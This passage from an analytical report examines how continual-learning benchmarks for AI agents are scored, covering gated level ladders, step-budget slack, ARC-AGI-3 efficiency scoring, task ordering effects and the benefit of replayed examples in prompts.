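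Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best, passing 42.17% of the 600 levels with one submission and 47.67% with two. In the second run, it completed 28 of the 120 ladders. The median configuration in that run passed level 1 in 62.5% of ladders but completed only 8.3% of them. The six models tested in both the Hermes Agent and OpenClaw harnesses passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw in the second run.

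Allowing a second submission raised the scores of 16 of the 17 configurations, with a median gain of 5.3 percentage points. This gain reflects both feedback and another attempt. It doesn't measure what agents learned from earlier ladders, because they kept their notes in both runs. The exam's team say that measuring this would require a run that resets the agent's stored knowledge before each ladder but keeps the same model, tasks, feedback and budgets. That comparison would still leave out what agents learn between the levels of a single ladder.

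### Why pass rates on a gated ladder are hard to interpret

Claude Opus 5's results with one submission show why we can't infer rising difficulty or learning from the pass rates at successive levels.

| Level | Ladders that reached it | Ladders that passed it | Cumulative pass rate | Conditional pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 95 | 79% | 79% |
| 2 | 95 | 59 | 49% | 62% |
| 3 | 59 | 45 | 38% | 76% |
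| 4 | 45 | 30 | 25% | 67% |
| 5 | 30 | 24 | 20% | 80% |

The cumulative rate at each level is the share of all 120 ladders in which the agent passed that level and every level before it, so it can never go up from one level to the next. It falls from 79% to 20%, but most of that fall would occur even if the levels didn't get harder. If every level were exactly as hard as the first and the agent passed each one 79% of the time, its cumulative rate would still fall to 31% by level 5.

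The conditional rate at each level counts only the ladders that reached that level. An agent tends to fail early on the ladders that suit it least, so the ones that remain are increasingly those it was good at from the start. The rise from 62% at level 2 to 80% at level 5 therefore doesn't by itself show that the agent was learning or that the later levels were easier.

This selection can produce a convincing learning curve without any learning. Suppose an agent that never learns attempts 120 ladders whose levels never get harder. In 60 of them the work suits it, and it passes each level 90% of the time. In the other 60, it passes each level 40% of the time. On average it passes level 1 in 54 of the first group and 24 of the second, or 65% overall. The favourable ladders now make up 54 of the 78 that continue, so the conditional pass rate rises to 75% at level 2. By level 5 it reaches 88%,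 while the cumulative rate has fallen to 30%. A reader could wrongly infer from the conditional rate that the agent was improving, or from the cumulative rate that the tasks were getting harder.

Real results may reflect selection, learning and rising difficulty together. Learning would raise the conditional rate and difficulty would lower it, so even a flat series could hide large effects of both. Claude Opus 5's rates at levels 4 and 5 are imprecise, with standard errors of about 7 points, because they come from only 45 and 30 ladders. Across all configurations, the median conditional rate in the single-submission run rose at every step, from 50% at level 2 to 75% at level 5. The exam's team warn that this does not show that later assignments are easier, since selection and accumulated experience both contribute.

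Claude Opus 5 never reached level 3 on 61 of the 120 ladders, so it is unknown how it would have done there. This can be tested, because the exam allows a run to start at any level once someone has prepared the files that the earlier levels would have produced. If an agent with an empty store of notes attempted level 3 of all 120 ladders this way, its pass rate would measure the level's difficulty without selecting for ladders where an agent had reached it. Repeating this at every level would show whether difficulty rises.

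## What does a limit on the number of steps measure?

A step limit measures different things depending on how tight it is. If an agent may take only as many steps as the shortest solution needs, it has no spare steps for trial and error, so it succeeds only if it already knows what to do. A looser limit lets it explore and recover from mistakes, so the limit also measures how quickly it does these things. With unlimited steps, even an agent choosing at random would eventually complete a simulated household task, as long as no mistake was irreversible. The choice of limit can therefore change how large the benefit of earlier experience appears.

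### How a tight limit turns inefficiency into failure

A budget's slack is the number of steps it allows beyond the shortest solution. An advanced task in EmbodiedCLBench normally has a budget of 15 steps, with a slack of three. An agent that reaches the goal on step 15 succeeds, but one that would have reached it on step 16 fails and gets the same score as an agent that never came close.

Three extra steps don't allow for many mistakes. In the bedtime task, trying to walk to the lamp before looking at it is an invalid action, which presumably uses one step. If an agent is about to open the study desk but looks at the lamp instead, it probably has to look at the desk again before opening it, which would use two steps. Huang and colleagues do not say how many steps each kind of mistake uses.

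They tested how much the slack matters by varying it from zero to six extra steps for Qwen3.8-Flash in Hermes. With no slack, the agent had to pick the best of four options 12 times in a row, which an agent choosing at random would do about once in 17 million attempts. It completed none of the tasks zero-shot, 15% with trajectories in its prompt, and 7% with a skill summary.

Success rates rose in all three conditions as the step budget grew, and they rose faster when the agent had experience. At every budget, the agent did best with trajectories, next best with a skill summary and worst zero-shot. In the main experiment, which allowed three extra steps, the same agent scored 8% zero-shot, 33% with a skill summary and 44% with trajectories. The advantage of trajectories over zero-shot was 15 points with no extra steps and 36 points with three.

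The zero-slack scores are consistent with a test on the benchmark's usual 100 advanced tasks. If there were 100 tasks, the benefit of experience is unlikely to be due to chance. Even with skill summaries, seven tasks changed from failure to success and none changed the other way. If summaries had no effect, all seven changes would go in the same direction only one time in 64. The difference between trajectories and summaries is less certain, at about 1.8 standard errors.

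The constant ranking adds little to this evidence, because results at different budgets are not independent. An agent that can complete a task with no extra steps can normally complete it with six extra.

### A simple model of the step budget

Huang and colleagues conclude that agents with experience benefit more from additional steps. These agents may be better at recovering from mistakes, or they may simply make fewer. In a simple model, making fewer mistakes would be enough to widen the gap between agents with and without experience, though this is an illustration and not a finding from the benchmark.

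Suppose an agent picks the best option with probability p at every step, regardless of what happened before. The shortest path has L steps, the slack is s, and each wrong choice costs c steps. Then

probability of success = Σ C(L + j − 1, j) × p^L × (1 − p)^j, summed over j from 0 to ⌊s/c⌋

Here j is the number of mistakes, and ⌊s/c⌋, which is s/c rounded down, is the most mistakes the slack can cover. The L correct choices the agent needs contribute a factor of p^L, and the j wrong ones contribute (1 − p)^j. The last choice must be correct, so C(L + j − 1, j) is the number of ways to place the mistakes among the choices before it.

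With no slack, the formula reduces to p^L. An agent that chooses correctly 85% of the time would complete 38% of six-step tasks and 14% of twelve-step tasks. The longer tasks are harder only because they require more correct choices.

The 15% success rate with trajectories and no slack implies that p is about 0.854. With three extra steps, the model predicts a success rate of 83% if a mistake uses up one step and 41% if it uses up two. Huang and colleagues report 42% in one experiment and 44% in another. For skill summaries, fitting p to the 7% success rate with no slack gives predictions of 65% and 24% in the same two cases, and the reported rate is 33%.

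The good fit for trajectories does not prove that mistakes usually use up two steps, because the agent could produce similar results if it found some tasks much easier than others. Suppose it chooses correctly 92% of the time on 40 of the tasks but half the time on the other 60. Even if a mistake uses up one step, the agent would complete 15% of the tasks with no slack and only 40% with three extra steps. An agent that keeps repeating the same wrong choice would also gain less from slack than the model predicts.

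The model also gives a rough idea of why the advanced tasks are so much harder than the basic ones. The same agent completed 58.9% of the basic tasks zero-shot. If we assume it had three extra steps on those tasks too, an agent with the same accuracy per choice would complete 16% of the advanced tasks if each mistake used up one step, and 25% if each used up two. The real agent completed 8%, so the individual choices were probably harder as well.

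However, in the model, most of the drop comes from a longer path with the same slack. Three extra steps are half the length of a basic task but only a quarter of the length of an advanced one. If the slack doubled with the path, to six extra steps, the predicted success rates on advanced tasks would be 52% and 66%, close to the rate on basic tasks. Giving every task the same slack therefore widens the difference in difficulty between short and long tasks.

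The table below compares two imaginary agents on a twelve-step task where each mistake uses up two steps. One agent chooses correctly 72% of the time and the other 85%. When the limit allows three extra steps, the first agent scores roughly the same as the zero-shot agent.

| Extra steps | Success at 72% accuracy | Success at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 14% |
| 3 | 8% | 40% |
| 6 | 36% | 82% |
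| 12 | 78% | 99% |

Neither agent is better at using extra steps, but the gap between their success rates grows from 12 points with no extra steps to 46 points with six. It then falls to 21 points with twelve, because the more accurate agent has almost no room left to improve. The ratio between the two rates falls throughout. Researchers should therefore report the step limit with any gain from experience, such as the 36 points in the main experiment.

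### Cut-offs, difficulty settings and efficiency scores

How tight a step limit should be depends on its purpose. A limit meant to save money by stopping hopeless runs should be loose enough that few successful runs would reach it, while one meant to make a task harder has to be tight enough to turn some slow successes into failures. EmbodiedCLBench's limit of three extra steps clearly does more than stop hopeless runs, since success rates were still rising when more steps were allowed.

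A designer who cares about efficiency can also score it directly. Suppose a household task takes at least 12 steps, and one agent finishes it in 15 and another in 16. With a limit of 15 steps, the first passes and the second fails. Dividing the minimum number of steps by the number taken gives scores of 80% and 75%, which better reflect how similar the agents are. Robotics researchers evaluate navigation with a measure of this kind, called success weighted by path length.

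### How ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) adapted that idea to unfamiliar computer games, comparing agents with people instead of with the shortest path. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo an action or click on a cell. It gets no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal.

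Each game is a series of levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine ideas from earlier ones, so a game is a short sequence of tasks of rising difficulty. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, which limits how much an agent can rely on knowledge from training. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games. Another 110 games are private. The foundation uses 55 to test leading models and 55 for a competition.

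For each level, let h be the human baseline and a the number of actions the agent took. Then

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that matches the baseline gets full credit. One that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The foundation squares the ratio because it considers half credit too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions. Only actions in the game count, so thinking and using tools don't lower the score.

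*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes the squaring as a penalty on exploration. But the people who set the baseline were also playing for the first time and, like the agent, had to explore to learn the rules. The score therefore penalises an agent only for exploring and planning less efficiently than they did.

Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more, and the last level of a five-level game contributes a third of the score. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that completes the first three of five levels can get at most 6/15, or 40%, however efficient it was. The overall result is the average across games.

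An agent can score 100% without matching the human baseline on every level, because it earns up to 115% for a level it completes in fewer actions. (The paper's text gives this maximum, but its formula gives 1.15 squared, or 132%.) In a five-level game, an agent would score exactly 100% if it took twice the human number of actions on level 1, matched the baseline on the next three levels and earned 115% on level 5.

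The human baseline is harder to beat on later levels than it may seem. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it, using the slower of the middle two when the number of people was even. The foundation could include a game if at least two of the ten people completed every level, so the baseline for a late level may come from only a few people who were good at that game. The same selection affects the later levels of a gated ladder.

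ARC-AGI-3 also stops an agent once it has taken five times the human median number of actions on a level. The foundation does this because testing a leading model on all the games can cost tens of thousands of dollars. It argues that the cut-off has a negligible effect on scores, because an agent that needed more actions would get at most 4% for the level.

That argument leaves out the later levels. Suppose an agent takes six times the human number of actions on level 2 of a five-level game, because it is slow to grasp one rule, and then matches people on every other level. Without the cut-off, it would score 87%. If the cut-off ends the game, as the paper's wording suggests, it would score 7%. The cut-off has little effect on scores only if agents that struggle this badly on one level rarely do well on the next.

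### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best of four leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later set a record of 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 then raised it to 30.2%, The Decoder reported.

Changes to the harness also raised scores. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described two harness settings, one that kept GPT-5.6's reasoning from one request to the next and one that condensed the conversation when it grew long. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past level 1.

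*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) explains the two setups in which the foundation now tests models. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup uses the developer's own system to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the most recent standard scores, and ARC Prize's results table lists the latest adapted scores.

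| Model | Released or tested | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup. The adapted scores are now too close to the maximum to rank the best models. Smaller models still score very low on the games. In the same results table, Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 2.8% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 2.6%.

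The two setups use the same games, scoring and model weights, but differ in how much of its earlier work the model can still use. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 98.6% in the other when ARC Prize ran it at the maximum reasoning setting in both, so the gap is not due to different amounts of reasoning. A model that loses its reasoning about a game's rules probably has to use more actions to work them out again.

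If so, the efficiency score depends heavily on the kind of memory that in-context continual learning requires. But preserved reasoning also helps a model within a level, so the difference between the setups doesn't measure how much the model learned from earlier levels. To separate these effects, researchers could wipe the model's memory at the start of each level and keep everything else the same.

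An efficiency score based on actions can also reward an agent for thinking longer. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at the medium reasoning setting and 62.7% at the maximum. The maximum setting also cost less, about $26,000 instead of $48,000, because the model solved games in fewer actions and so made fewer requests. In other cases, an agent could raise its score by using much more computation to save only a few actions.

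Agents can also do well on these games with limited computing power. Frieder (2026) built a system, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using an open model on one graphics processor for nine hours without internet access. The agent tests its guesses about a game's rules in short batches of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files that remain available when its context window fills up. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so whatever it learned about them came from its prompt and these files.

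However, the score does not show how much the files contributed. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many design, training and computing choices, and one submission used a model whose weights were improved by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour during training.

In an earlier experiment in the foundation's paper, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one version of a public game without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built. On another public game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. The researchers had designed the harness around three other public games, so the foundation treats results like this as evidence that a harness tuned to known games may not help with new ones.

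### What a limit can hide

A pass-or-fail score doesn't show how close an agent was to finishing a task when it ran out of steps. In EmbodiedCLBench, roughly two thirds of the tasks that the agent could complete with trajectories and three extra steps would have counted as failures without those extra steps. Some of the remaining failures at the usual budget may also be tasks that the agent would have finished a step or two later.

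Old trajectories might enable an agent to complete tasks that it could never have completed otherwise, or they might only help it finish sooner. Both would raise the success rate at a tight step limit, but only the first would raise it with unlimited steps. Huang and colleagues found that the gap was still substantial with six extra steps, but this could happen in either case. In the simple model above, both agents would eventually finish every task, and the gap with six extra steps is still 46 points.

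A much looser limit would help tell these possibilities apart. Experimenters could let every run continue for, say, 60 steps and record when the agent reached the goal. They could then calculate the success rate at every smaller limit from the same runs. This works only if the agent isn't told its limit, because an agent told it has 15 steps may explore less than one told it has 60. If the success rates with and without experience converged by step 60, experience would mainly have saved time, but if they levelled off far apart, it would have let the agent solve tasks it otherwise couldn't.

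Limits can also hide work that an agent finished but never submitted. Suppose an agent has 20 actions to find a figure in a company's accounts. If it finds the right figure on action 17 and spends its last three actions checking it, it gets the same score as an agent that never opened the accounts. This can happen in any test where the agent has to submit an answer, including tests that limit something other than steps, such as Continual Learning Bench, which has a query budget. It can't happen in EmbodiedCLBench or ARC-AGI-3, because reaching the goal ends the task or level automatically.

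Such an agent could score higher after earlier experience just because it had learned when to submit. That skill is useful, but it's different from reading accounts, and experimenters couldn't tell from a higher success rate which of the two the agent had learned. They could find out by counting wrong answers, unfinished work and unsubmitted answers separately. If experience mainly reduced unsubmitted answers, the agent would have learned to manage its step budget rather than to understand the accounts better.

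## Does the order of the tasks matter?

The order of tasks can change an agent's score by several percentage points, but there is little evidence that going from easy to hard works better than other orders. In the closest test so far, agents that started with easier tasks did about as well overall as those that started with harder ones. Keeping related tasks together seems to help more reliably.

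### Two claims that need different tests

Huang and colleagues and Guan and colleagues tested only whether earlier tasks help an agent with later ones, not whether easy-to-hard is the best order. ContinualSkillBench, by Guan and colleagues, found that agents scored higher in the ordered stream than in isolated runs in 13 of 15 model-subject pairings. Neither experiment shows that the order helped, because another order might have produced the same gain.

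Guan and colleagues shuffled their tasks only to check how close together their own order places related tasks. They did not run any agent on a shuffled sequence.

To test whether order matters, experimenters should give the same agent the same tasks in three orders: easy to hard, shuffled, and hard to easy. They need several shuffles, because any single one might happen to be a good or bad order. After each sequence, they should stop the agent from storing anything new and test it on a fresh set of easy and hard tasks.

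The final test is important because scores collected during the stream can be misleading. Suppose an agent always does well on easy tasks, and experience of any 50 tasks raises its success on hard ones from 20% to 50%. If 50 easy tasks come first, the agent has that experience before it starts the hard tasks, whereas if the hard tasks come first, it attempts most of them with much less. Its average score over the stream would be higher in the easy-to-hard order even if it had learned the same amount by the end of both.

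### Easy first or hard first

Hu, Long and Wang (2026) came close to this design in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*. In each of two text simulators, they ran an easier and a harder kind of task in both orders, but without a shuffled run. In ALFWorld, a simulated home, the easier tasks involve putting an object somewhere, and the harder ones involve cleaning it first. With no stored experience, the model Qwen-Plus succeeded on 95% of the easier tasks and 54% of the harder ones. In BabyAI, a grid of rooms, it succeeded on 70% of the easier tasks, such as opening a door, and 49% of the harder ones, which involve finding an object.

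Each agent did 200 tasks of one kind and then 200 of the other, storing a record of every attempt. Some agents stored whole trajectories and others stored skill summaries. Before each task, the harness placed the best-matching record in the prompt. Hu and colleagues then tested the agents on 100 new tasks of each kind. The final success rates below are calculated from their reported scores and changes.

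| Simulator and type of record | Order | Easier tasks | Harder tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, trajectories | Easy first | 92.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% |
| ALFWorld, trajectories | Hard first | 91.5% | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| ALFWorld, summaries | Easy first | 96.0% | 72.0% | 84.0% |
| ALFWorld, summaries | Hard first | 94.5% | 62.0% | 78.3% |
| BabyAI, trajectories | Easy first | 67.0% | 46.0% | 56.5% |
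| BabyAI, trajectories | Hard first | 71.0% | 49.5% | 60.3% |
| BabyAI, summaries | Easy first | 65.5% | 55.0% | 60.3% |
| BabyAI, summaries | Hard first | 73.0% | 49.5% | 61.3% |

Starting with the easier tasks gave a better average only for summaries in ALFWorld, where the difference of almost six points was at most about twice its standard error. Hu and colleagues also tried two other ways of storing and retrieving summaries. Across all eight combinations, starting with the easier tasks gave a higher average in three and a lower one in five, and starting with the harder tasks scored only 0.3 points higher on average.

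Agents did slightly better on whichever kind of task came last, by 2.1 points for the harder tasks and 2.7 for the easier ones. Differences this small could be due to chance, especially as Hu and colleagues ran each condition only twice. The harness chose records by matching words, not by age, and it had records of the same kinds of task in either order. So any effect of order probably came from what the agent did and recorded in the second half of the stream.

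Doing easier tasks first did not always help agents with harder ones. Agents that stored trajectories scored 9.5 points lower on the harder ALFWorld tasks and 7.5 points lower on the harder BabyAI tasks when they had done the easier tasks first than when they had done only the harder ones. Agents that stored summaries scored 6.5 and 9 points higher, respectively. Hu and colleagues suggest that old trajectories can mislead an agent because they look relevant but lack a necessary step. An agent that has often picked up a bowl and put it straight in the fridge may do the same when it should wash the bowl first.

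### Keeping related tasks together

Shuffling a stream mixes easy tasks with hard ones, but it can also separate related tasks. In *LifeMem*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran agents through ten collections of tasks, including housework, online shopping and database queries. In their main stream, they grouped collections of the same kind and ordered the tasks within each kind roughly from easy to hard. In another stream, they shuffled all the tasks. Their harness groups trajectories that follow a similar procedure and writes a skill for each group.

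Shuffling the tasks lowered the average scores of two older models, GPT-4o-mini from 44.1 to 39.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 48.0 to 44.3. Each drop is roughly two standard errors. Without stored experience, the models scored 28.8 and 41.1, so shuffling removed about 30% of the benefit of experience for GPT-4o-mini and about half for DeepSeek.

These drops could come from losing either the grouping or the easy-to-hard progression. A further run by Qiu and colleagues suggests that grouping matters. They kept the shuffled stream but had the harness hold back new records until it had five from the same collection, then store them together. This recovered 45% of the drop with GPT-4o-mini and 65% with DeepSeek, without putting easier tasks before harder ones.

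The order also affected the gap in scores between harnesses. With GPT-4o-mini, LifeMem scored 2.3 points more than an older harness, ExpeL, in the grouped stream but only 0.3 points more in the shuffled one. A benchmark with a single order could therefore exaggerate or hide the advantage of one harness over another.

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) varied the relationships between tasks more deliberately. In its compositional streams, agents can reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks. For example, an agent might write a function that reads dates and later need it in a program that sorts invoices. In the naive streams, earlier tasks aren't guaranteed to provide anything reusable.

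The naive streams did little to distinguish between memory designs across coding, research and reasoning tasks. Gains were often small, and stored experience sometimes made agents worse. The compositional streams showed more clearly which designs helped agents learn. These results are more about which tasks to include than how to order them. They also mean that a test can find almost no learning simply because the agent had little to reuse.

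Sharing one store between unrelated tasks can cancel the benefit of experience. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes 27 shuffled streams of code-repair tasks from several families. An agent with one shared store performed slightly worse than one that never updated its store. When the harness filed skills by family and retrieved only those from the matching family, average performance was 0.063 higher than with the shared store, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging over many shuffles, as Continual Learning Bench also does, prevents one lucky order from determining the result, but it can't show which order is best.

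### Helpful and harmful histories in PATH-Bench

The team behind *PATH-Bench* measured how much each task helps with another. They took 120 coding tasks and 120 tool-use tasks. For each ordered pair of tasks in a set, they gave a model one task as a worked example and had it attempt the other. The gain is

M(i, j) = S(j | i) − S(j | ∅)

where S(j | i) is the model's score on task j with task i as the example, and S(j | ∅) is its score with no example. If a model solves a coding task in two of five attempts on its own and in four of five with the example, the gain is 40 points.

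Three models each voted on whether the gain was positive, zero or negative, and the team used a pair only if at least two models agreed. This rule is lenient, because 78% of pairs would pass if each model picked its answer at random. About 86% of the coding pairs passed. A separate check gives better evidence that the labels are meaningful. Scores rose by 9 to 14 points when the prompt included three to twelve coding tasks labeled helpful, and fell by 10 to 16 points when it included the same number labeled harmful.

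The team then built each stream around one "probe" task that the agent attempts repeatedly:

1. The agent attempts the probe with an empty store.
2. It does five helpful tasks as a warm-up and attempts the probe again.
3. It does 100 more tasks, with the probe returning after every six to twelve.

The agent stores nothing from the probe, so a lasting change in its score on the probe should come from the other tasks. In a helpful history, 70% of the 100 tasks help with the probe, and in a harmful history, 70% make it harder.

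Eight agents, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, completed 50 streams of each type. In coding, all eight scored lower at the end of the harmful histories than after the warm-up, by 0.8 to 14.3 points. Five also scored lower at the end of the helpful histories, so even mostly useful experience did not reliably preserve an early gain. In tool use, scores stayed within about five points of the warm-up score, and harmful histories were not consistently worse than helpful ones.

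The two types of history are hard to compare directly because the team sampled their streams separately. Judging by the published averages, one coding agent, which retrieves similar old trajectories, gained 20 points from the warm-up before the harmful histories but only 6 before the helpful ones, so it had a much larger gain to lose in the harmful histories.

A smaller coding experiment avoids this problem by using the same probes in every condition. The agent attempts the probe three times, with five tasks after the first attempt and five more after the second. The tasks in each batch are either all helpful or all harmful. All eight agents improved after a helpful first batch. After a harmful one, four improved and four got worse.

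Recent tasks tended to have the most influence. Seven of the eight agents recovered by the next attempt when a helpful batch followed a harmful one, and five lost part of their gains when the order was reversed. This suggests putting the most useful tasks, which are not necessarily the easiest, shortly before a hard one.

Only a preliminary experiment put the same tasks in different orders. Four agents did the same 50 tasks in two orders, with three runs of each. CLIN dropped from first to fourth in average performance, and another agent rose from second to first. The paper gives rankings without scores, so the differences may have been tiny. Even if the four agents were equally good, chance alone would change their ranking 23 times in 24. The paper also doesn't report how either order relates to task difficulty.

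Some of the harm from earlier tasks can be avoided. The PATH-Bench team added a step in which a model decides whether to use the retrieved experience, summarise it or ignore it. This reduced forgetting by 0.5 to 17 points for all three agents they tested, in both coding and tool use and with both types of history.

### What a simple model of attention predicts

Li and colleagues used their simplified transformer to work out when earlier tasks help or harm. In each task, the model predicts a number y from a list of d numbers, x. The correct answer is y = w · x, where w is a list of weights that is fixed within each task and not given to the model. The prompt contains M worked examples of one task, then M of the next, and so on. The model makes its predictions with a single layer of masked linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that lets a transformer use earlier text.

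This layer averages over all the examples so far. If the prompts in training were long and the inputs are standardised, its expected squared error on task t is approximately

error ≈ (d + 1)/(t²M) × Σ‖w(s)‖² + ‖(1/t) Σ w(s) − w(t)‖²

where both sums run over the tasks from s = 1 to t. The first part is variance, the error that comes from having a limited number of examples. Examples of other tasks can reduce it too. The second part is bias, which arises because the layer uses the average of all the tasks' weights in place of the current task's own. This is how the tasks interfere with each other. Li and colleagues' full formula also includes the error that even the best linear rule would make, which is zero for these tasks.

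An earlier task does harm when it adds more bias than it removes variance. Suppose there is one earlier task, both sets of weights have length one, and the angle between them is θ. The earlier task halves the variance, from (d + 1)/M to half that amount, and adds a bias of (1 − cos θ)/2. The total error therefore rises if

1 − cos θ > (d + 1)/M

With nine inputs and 20 examples per task, the earlier task does harm if the angle is more than 60 degrees. With 100 examples per task, the threshold falls to 26 degrees. The more examples the model has of the current task, the more similar an earlier task must be to help.

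The experiments with agents show a similar pattern. Trajectories from easier tasks helped in EmbodiedCLBench, where the agents had no experience of the harder tasks, but hurt performance in Hu and colleagues' experiment, where the agents had already done 200 of the harder tasks. This difference in experience may explain the opposite results, but the two experiments also differ in many other ways.

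The simple model gives no reason to prefer an easy-to-hard order. It weights all earlier tasks equally, so rearranging them doesn't change its answer on the last task. If it is asked about any of the tasks at the end of the prompt, its answer is also the same in every order. Li and colleagues still find that forgetting depends on order, because they measure forgetting as the change from the model's original answer on a task, and that original answer depends on which tasks came before.

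They also tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on classifying news stories by topic. With one example of each task, putting the sentiment classification example first lowered accuracy on news topics from 73.6% to 58.0%. With 19 examples of each, putting the sentiment examples first no longer lowered accuracy. Under the simple model, the bias would remain, so the language model had probably become better at telling the two tasks apart.

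However, when Li and colleagues asked about sentiment again at the end of the prompt, accuracy was only 53.6% even with 19 examples, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. When the prompt contained no news examples, accuracy was 92.2%. Sentiment always came first in this experiment, so it shows interference between tasks but not which order is better.

The theory is a poor guide to the best order for real agents. An agent chooses its own actions, so what it learns from an early task can change the records it makes of later ones. A harness usually selects a few records instead of weighting them all equally. The prediction tasks also don't build on each other, so the theory can't show whether an agent should learn to operate a lamp before it tries to prepare a whole room.

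## Does more experience in the prompt help more?

In most experiments, the first few examples bring most of the benefit, while further ones add little, raise the cost and sometimes lower the score. The clearest exception is that strong models playing unfamiliar games kept improving over several rounds, probably because they could learn something new from each round.

### An early test with databases, commands and graphs

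*LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) has three kinds of task, which an agent takes in a fixed order. In 500 database tasks, the agent writes queries, for example to list the available vehicles by price. In 500 operating-system tasks, it types Linux commands, for example to create a group of users and give it a shared folder. The other 396 tasks use a knowledge graph, a store of facts in which named relations connect people, places and things. The agent answers each question by following these relations in two to nine actions.

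The harness replays only the most recent successful trajectories. The agent collects them as it works through the stream, so a setting of 64 examples is a maximum. Even an agent that succeeds 78% of the time needs about 80 tasks to collect 64.

The harness uses automatic checks to determine which attempts succeeded. Outside a benchmark, an agent may have to judge this for itself. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that judged its own attempts was right only 70% of the time, and its success rate fell by about five points.

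The table shows Zheng and colleagues' success rates by number of examples. A dash means that the run exhausted the computer's memory.

| Task and model | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 41% | 73% | 75% | 77% | 78% |
| Database, Llama-3.1-70B | 81% | 83% | 86% | 88% | 88% | 90% |
| Database, Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 71% | 76% | 74% | – | – |
| Database, Qwen2.5-32B | 82% | 77% | 71% | 72% | 74% | – |
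| Operating system, Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 46% | 50% | 50% | 42% | 44% |
| Knowledge graph, Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 35% | 33% | – | – | – |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gained 59 points on the database tasks, 54 of them from the first four examples. The next 60 examples added five points, which is less than two standard errors. On the operating-system tasks, its success rate peaked at 50% and then fell to about where it started.

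Qwen2.5-32B got worse with replay. Its score fell 11 points with four examples, about four standard errors, and was only three points above that low with 32 examples. Llama-3.1-70B started at almost the same level and gained nine points, so a high starting score doesn't explain the drop. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models' design is the cause, but they did not test this.

The exact shape of these curves is uncertain. In a later experiment in the same paper, Llama-3.1-8B scored 51% on the database tasks with one example, 63% with four and 61% with 16. The 16-example score is 14 points below the one in the table, nearly five standard errors, so something other than the sample of tasks must have differed. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Both experiments show a large gain from the first four examples, but the agent's scores after that differ between them.

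### Memory limits and voting

Knowledge-graph trajectories are long because the environment lists every available relation each time the agent requests them. In the later experiment, prompts with 16 examples averaged about 56,000 tokens for the knowledge graph and 18,000 for the database. Such prompts can exceed the memory of the processors running the model even when they fit in its context window. Even a prompt within both limits can be too long for the model to use well.

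Zheng and colleagues address this problem by splitting the examples into groups. The model makes a prediction from a separate prompt for each group, and the harness takes the most common prediction. With 16 examples in 16 groups, for instance, each prompt contains one example, and the harness chooses from 16 predictions.

This raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on the database tasks from 61% to 75%, while the average prompt shrank from 17,874 tokens to 2,888. On the knowledge graph tasks, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 19% to 36%. But Llama-3.1-8B gained only two points on the knowledge graph tasks, and Qwen2.5-7B did only one point better on the database tasks with 16 votes than with no examples.

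Voting saves memory but not computation. The token counts appear to be averages per prompt, since 2,888 tokens is too few for 16 prompts with one example each. If so, 16 votes on a database task use about 46,000 input tokens, more than twice as many as a single prompt with all 16 examples.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the additional examples. Choosing the most common of several answers can raise a model's score even when every prompt is the same. Llama-3.1-8B scored 51% with one example and one vote, and 75% with votes from 16 prompts that each contained a different example. Putting the same example in all 16 prompts would separate the effect of voting from the effect of the different examples, but Zheng and colleagues did not report such a test.

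### Conflicting evidence on difficulty

Zheng and colleagues conclude that replay helps most on complex database tasks. They graded difficulty by the combination of query skills each task needs. With replay, success rose from 49% to 62% on hard tasks, but only from 70% to 76% on easy ones.

These figures can't belong to any of the models in the main results. An agent's overall success rate must lie between its rates on the easiest and hardest groups, so an agent with these figures would score between 49% and 70% overall with no examples. None of the seven models tested on the database scored in that range. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model, scored 19%. The difficulty results must come from an unnamed model or a different setup, so they don't show which tasks produced Llama-3.1-8B's 59-point gain.

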